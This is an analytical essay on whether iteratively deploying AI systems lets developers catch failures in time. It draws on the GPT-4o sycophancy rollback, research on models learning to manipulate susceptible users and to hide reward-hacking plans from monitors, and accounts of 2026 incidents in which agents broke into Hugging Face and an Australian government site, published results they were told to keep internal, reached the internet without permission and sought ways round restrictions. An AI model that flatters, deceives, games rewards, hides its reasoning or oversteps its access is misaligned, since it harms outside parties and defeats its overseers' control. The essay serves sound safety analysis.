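OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, argues that releasing AI systems reveals misuse and faults that nobody predicted, and gives society time to adapt. This assumes that AI improves in steps, as OpenAI now expects, so that laboratories can learn something about each system from the similar one before it. If a dangerous system instead arrived suddenly after a long line of weak ones, experience with those would help little. Laboratories could practise only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did with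 GPT‑2.

OpenAI attaches conditions to its policy of iterative deployment. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms from deployment shifted. In 2025 it added that it might confine a risky model to secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. It also conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Altman says that iterative deployment isn't the company's only safety strategy, and he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and rivals to solve serious problems before going further.

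Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, objected to the burden of proof in the company's 2025 statement, which he said favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). For a rare failure, that evidence may not exist until the failure has happened.

OpenAI's position moved closer to Brundage's during 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) still concluded that problems with an internal model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. By 28 September, the company was saying in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and becomes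 more likely to repeat the highly rated ones. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that developers should demonstrate their safeguards before models cross each new threshold of capability. The policy that Brundage criticised required evidence of danger before a company stopped, whereas these proposals would require evidence of safety before it continued.

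### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

The best-documented test of iterative deployment is an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response using several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, like the predicted actions in X's ranking formula. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

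Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.5 on the new one, expected thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the existing signals have a weight of 1 and thumbs ratings a weight of $w$, the totals are $0.8 + 0.5w$ and $0.6 + 0.9w$, so the flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.5. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, but its early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including how the model used its memory of the user, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the engineers tested it separately.

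Before release, the combined model also generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run on stored questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody singled out flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT‑4o for a while, but OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the model.

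OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

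OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, to its release checks. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the A/B results are good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that OpenAI found the fault within three days, removed it by the fifth or sixth, and now tests for it. Critics can reply that the feedback loop created the fault, because users' thumbs-up ratings had rewarded flattery, and that the A/B test results then favored the flawed model. Those ratings are a proxy, like the engagement scores that recommenders use. The critics have the better argument about what the release itself contributed. Testers had noticed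 something odd before the release, so OpenAI could have investigated for another week without exposing the public.

The rollback also fixed only the model, not the effects of advice it had already given. If the update led even one in 100,000 weekly users to make an irreversible decision, that would be up to 5,000 people. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier.

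### Users who reward manipulation

Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could have noticed the flattery, but training on user feedback can also produce a fault that most users never see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already found this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), where they trained language models to win approval from simulated users. A model learned to tell users that it had made a booking when the booking had failed. In one conversation, a model told a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

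The arithmetic of averages explains why training would favour this. Suppose half of all conversations get a thumbs-up, and manipulation raises the figure to 90% among the susceptible 2% but lowers it to 20% among the rest. A model that manipulates everyone gets 21.4%. A model that manipulates only the susceptible gets

$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.50 = 50.8\%,$$

which is better than the 50% it would get by behaving well. An A/B test with about 62,500 users in each group could detect that rise of 0.8 percentage points, and the company would count it as an improvement.

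Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out harmful responses. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in real products, because simulated users may be easier to manipulate than people and companies combine user feedback with other signals.

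Later work with real people supports the weaker claim that users reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. Participants who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. OpenAI said that one of its remedies would be to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, as YouTube had done with surveys, but people who like being flattered may stay satisfied for a long time.

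### When the system acts

A flattering chatbot can do harm only through a person, who may ignore it, but an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, can do harm directly, often to somebody who has never used it. If an agent finishes a job by breaking into another company's computer, its user may see only that the job is done and press thumbs-up, which would reward the break-in. The other company can't give the agent feedback, just as residents of a side street can't tell a navigation app to stop sending cars past their houses.

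A rollback also can't undo what an agent has already done. OpenAI describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that published a result on a public website despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already used it in their own work. No harm came of this because the result was only a faster way to train a small language model, but a quick withdrawal would have been just as ineffective if the model had published stolen medical records.

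Detection can also take much longer than the three days OpenAI needed to recognise the flattery, which users had noticed as soon as they read the answers. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government website, in a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, between 44 and 74 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

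In July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report of August 2026. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, also explains that the company held back a finished model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, and now requires a safety review before each stage from training to release.

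### Do costly errors leave time to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect serious errors to slow the feedback loop enough for people and institutions to keep up. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. In both cases, better performance produced better data, which improved performance further. AlphaZero took a few hours, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how much more driving developers could allow in each round than in the one before.

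That limit has a large effect on the total time. If a developer can multiply its driving by at most a factor $g$ in each round, the number of rounds it needs to expand from $N_0$ miles to $N$ is

$$m = \frac{\ln (N/N_0)}{\ln g}.$$

A thousandfold expansion takes three rounds if each can be ten times larger than the last, but ten rounds if each can only double. If every round needs two years of driving and analysis, the expansion takes 6 years in the first case and 20 in the second.

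Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays elsewhere. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and companies and hospitals are reluctant to share private data, so the loop has to run separately in each industry and sometimes in each organisation. Even in booking travel, mistakes are too costly for agents to learn easily by trial and error. Regulators add further limits in high-stakes work. OpenAI describes two schools of thought about AI. In one, "normal technology", society has a chance to adapt and ordinary public policy should work.

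*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that institutions may adopt AI slowly but denies that this makes AI normal, because slow adoption is evidence about the institutions and a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. The reply also disputes the comparison with electricity, since earlier technologies helped people think and act, whereas AI can increasingly do both itself. This is a serious objection to the word "normal" but a weaker one to the claim about time, because a hospital that takes 20 years to trust a new system has 20 years to find its faults, however strange the system is.

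The stronger objection is that nothing forces a laboratory that controls the whole loop to go slowly. OpenAI took the GPT‑4o update from a small A/B test to all its users in two days. Narayanan and Kapoor also say the risks of AI arise mainly in deployment, not development, yet the incidents of July and September 2026 happened during evaluation and training, when no hospital or road authority had a chance to refuse permission. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the laboratory had in effect deployed its agents once the agents could reach other people's computers, and that the pauses were the slowdown they had predicted. The pauses fit their argument, but they began only after outsiders had been harmed.

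### Hidden faults and final failures

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, agrees that engineers usually succeed by building something, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that people will probably fix the problems with AI that they can see, so most of the remaining danger lies in those they can't. A problem can stay hidden because a model deliberately conceals it, or simply because nobody checks for it. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets a design that works. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design could also be used to make a bomb, so testing doesn't reveal the danger.

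Wentworth is especially worried about training on human approval, because it rewards a model for looking good as well as for being good. An OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), describes a version of this problem. A model cheated on programming tasks, and its reasoning often included its plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised such plans heavily, the model kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down.

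Even ordinary repairs can increase the share of a model's remaining faults that developers can't see. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which the developers can see 90, and training removes 85 of those. The total falls to 15, but the hidden share rises from 10% to 67%. A lender that retrains on its own loans ends up in a similar position. Whether this is a good result for the developers depends on how much harm the ten hidden faults can do.

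Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humanity has to get AI right on the "first critical try", the first time a system is powerful enough to kill everyone if it has the wrong goals. Such a failure would be a trap in the mathematical sense, a state that nobody can leave. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, compares the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe on the ground for years, but conditions in space are different, and nobody can bring the probe back to fix it. On this view, repairing the faults found in weaker systems is enough only if the repairs also work on a system more capable than any the engineers have tested them on.

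OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to learn by deploying AI systems. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. MIRI also objects to the implication that the only meaningful evidence comes from what companies like OpenAI build.

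OpenAI's best reply is that waiting may not produce the missing knowledge. Probably nobody would have predicted from theory alone how a model would behave after hours of unsupervised work, and OpenAI learned something about this by watching one. It can also seek such evidence in secure settings instead of through public release, which meets part of MIRI's objection. Narayanan and Kapoor reject an earlier step in Yudkowsky's argument. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they think people can prevent it from gaining enough power for one failure to be final, for example by auditing systems and restricting what they can access. They admit that their argument might fail if a single company became so large that its accident could bring down civilisation, or if an agent escaped and copied itself.

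### Whether small failures come first

Both sides could accept the feedback loop if every serious failure gave a clear and early warning. A simple model shows how good the warnings would have to be. Suppose a fault causes serious failures at an average rate of $\lambda$ a month and visible small failures $k$ times as often, and that developers need $D$ months to repair it after the first small one. If the failures occur independently, the chance of a serious failure before the repair is

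$$P = 1 - \frac{k}{k+1}\,e^{-\lambda D}.$$

If a fault causes one small failure a month and 100 small failures for every serious one, and the repair takes a month, $P$ is about 2%. If the repair takes a year, $P$ is about 12%. For failures that society can recover from, 2% may be acceptable. But if 20 such faults turn up over successive models, the chance that at least one causes a serious failure is about 33%, even with one-month repairs. Yudkowsky's argument is about failures that end the series, so a ratio of 100 to 1 would not reassure him. If a fault causes no visible small failures, $k$ is zero and the formula gives $P = 1$, because nobody starts the repair.

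There were many warnings in 2025 and 2026. Testers sensed something wrong with GPT‑4o before its release. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had paused internal use of its long-running model because the model kept looking for ways round its restrictions. In one case, the model openly explained what it was doing, both to its user and in its reasoning. California's November suit against OpenAI alleges that Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the allegation is right, small failures have been common.

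The Australian case was a warning that OpenAI discovered too late to use. The agent gained access more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI didn't find out until weeks after the attack. We also can't learn much about Wentworth's hidden faults from the record, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed.

### Whether companies act on warnings

OpenAI has acted quickly once a problem became obvious. It withdrew the GPT‑4o update within days. After problems with its long-running model, it turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause the work. It then recreated some of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions that the safeguards missed to be minor. This evidence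 is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the kind of failure that had led it to build them.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that such repairs can be too narrow to prevent surprises in other settings. OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the long-running model several weeks earlier. But only a week before that report, agents in a security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face. Detection has since improved, at least in training, where OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September incident within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

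Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. This is an improvement on self-reporting, but the first reports will show more clearly than the announcement whether OpenAI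 acts on unwelcome findings.

### Whether caution survives competition

A company that pauses gives its rivals time to catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that caution can still benefit a company, using self-driving cars as their example. Waymo, which they describe as the most safety-conscious of four major companies, became the leader, while Cruise shut down and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They believe safety was part of the reason. But four companies are a small sample, and California contributed to this outcome by suspending Cruise's permits.

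So far, competition has not prevented AI laboratories from pausing. OpenAI paused in September despite what it says was "a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of voluntary caution than a pause after a break-in would be. The company will now also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

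Some failures take much longer to surface than these delays lasted. An intrusion like the Australian one, which went unnoticed for at least 44 days, could easily stay hidden through a 14-day wait. The companies also paused while their main rivals were expressing similar fears, so the pauses don't show what either would do if a competitor refused to slow down.

Amodei hopes that good practice will spread through what he calls a "race to the top", in which a responsible company attracts staff and customers and its rivals copy it. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, so it pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to behave better. He considers Anthropic's safety standard far too low to make up for the added speed.

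Competition could also weaken the safeguards between pauses, when fewer people are watching. California's suit accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet. Even if the state wins, it won't be able to suspend a permit, as it could with Cruise.
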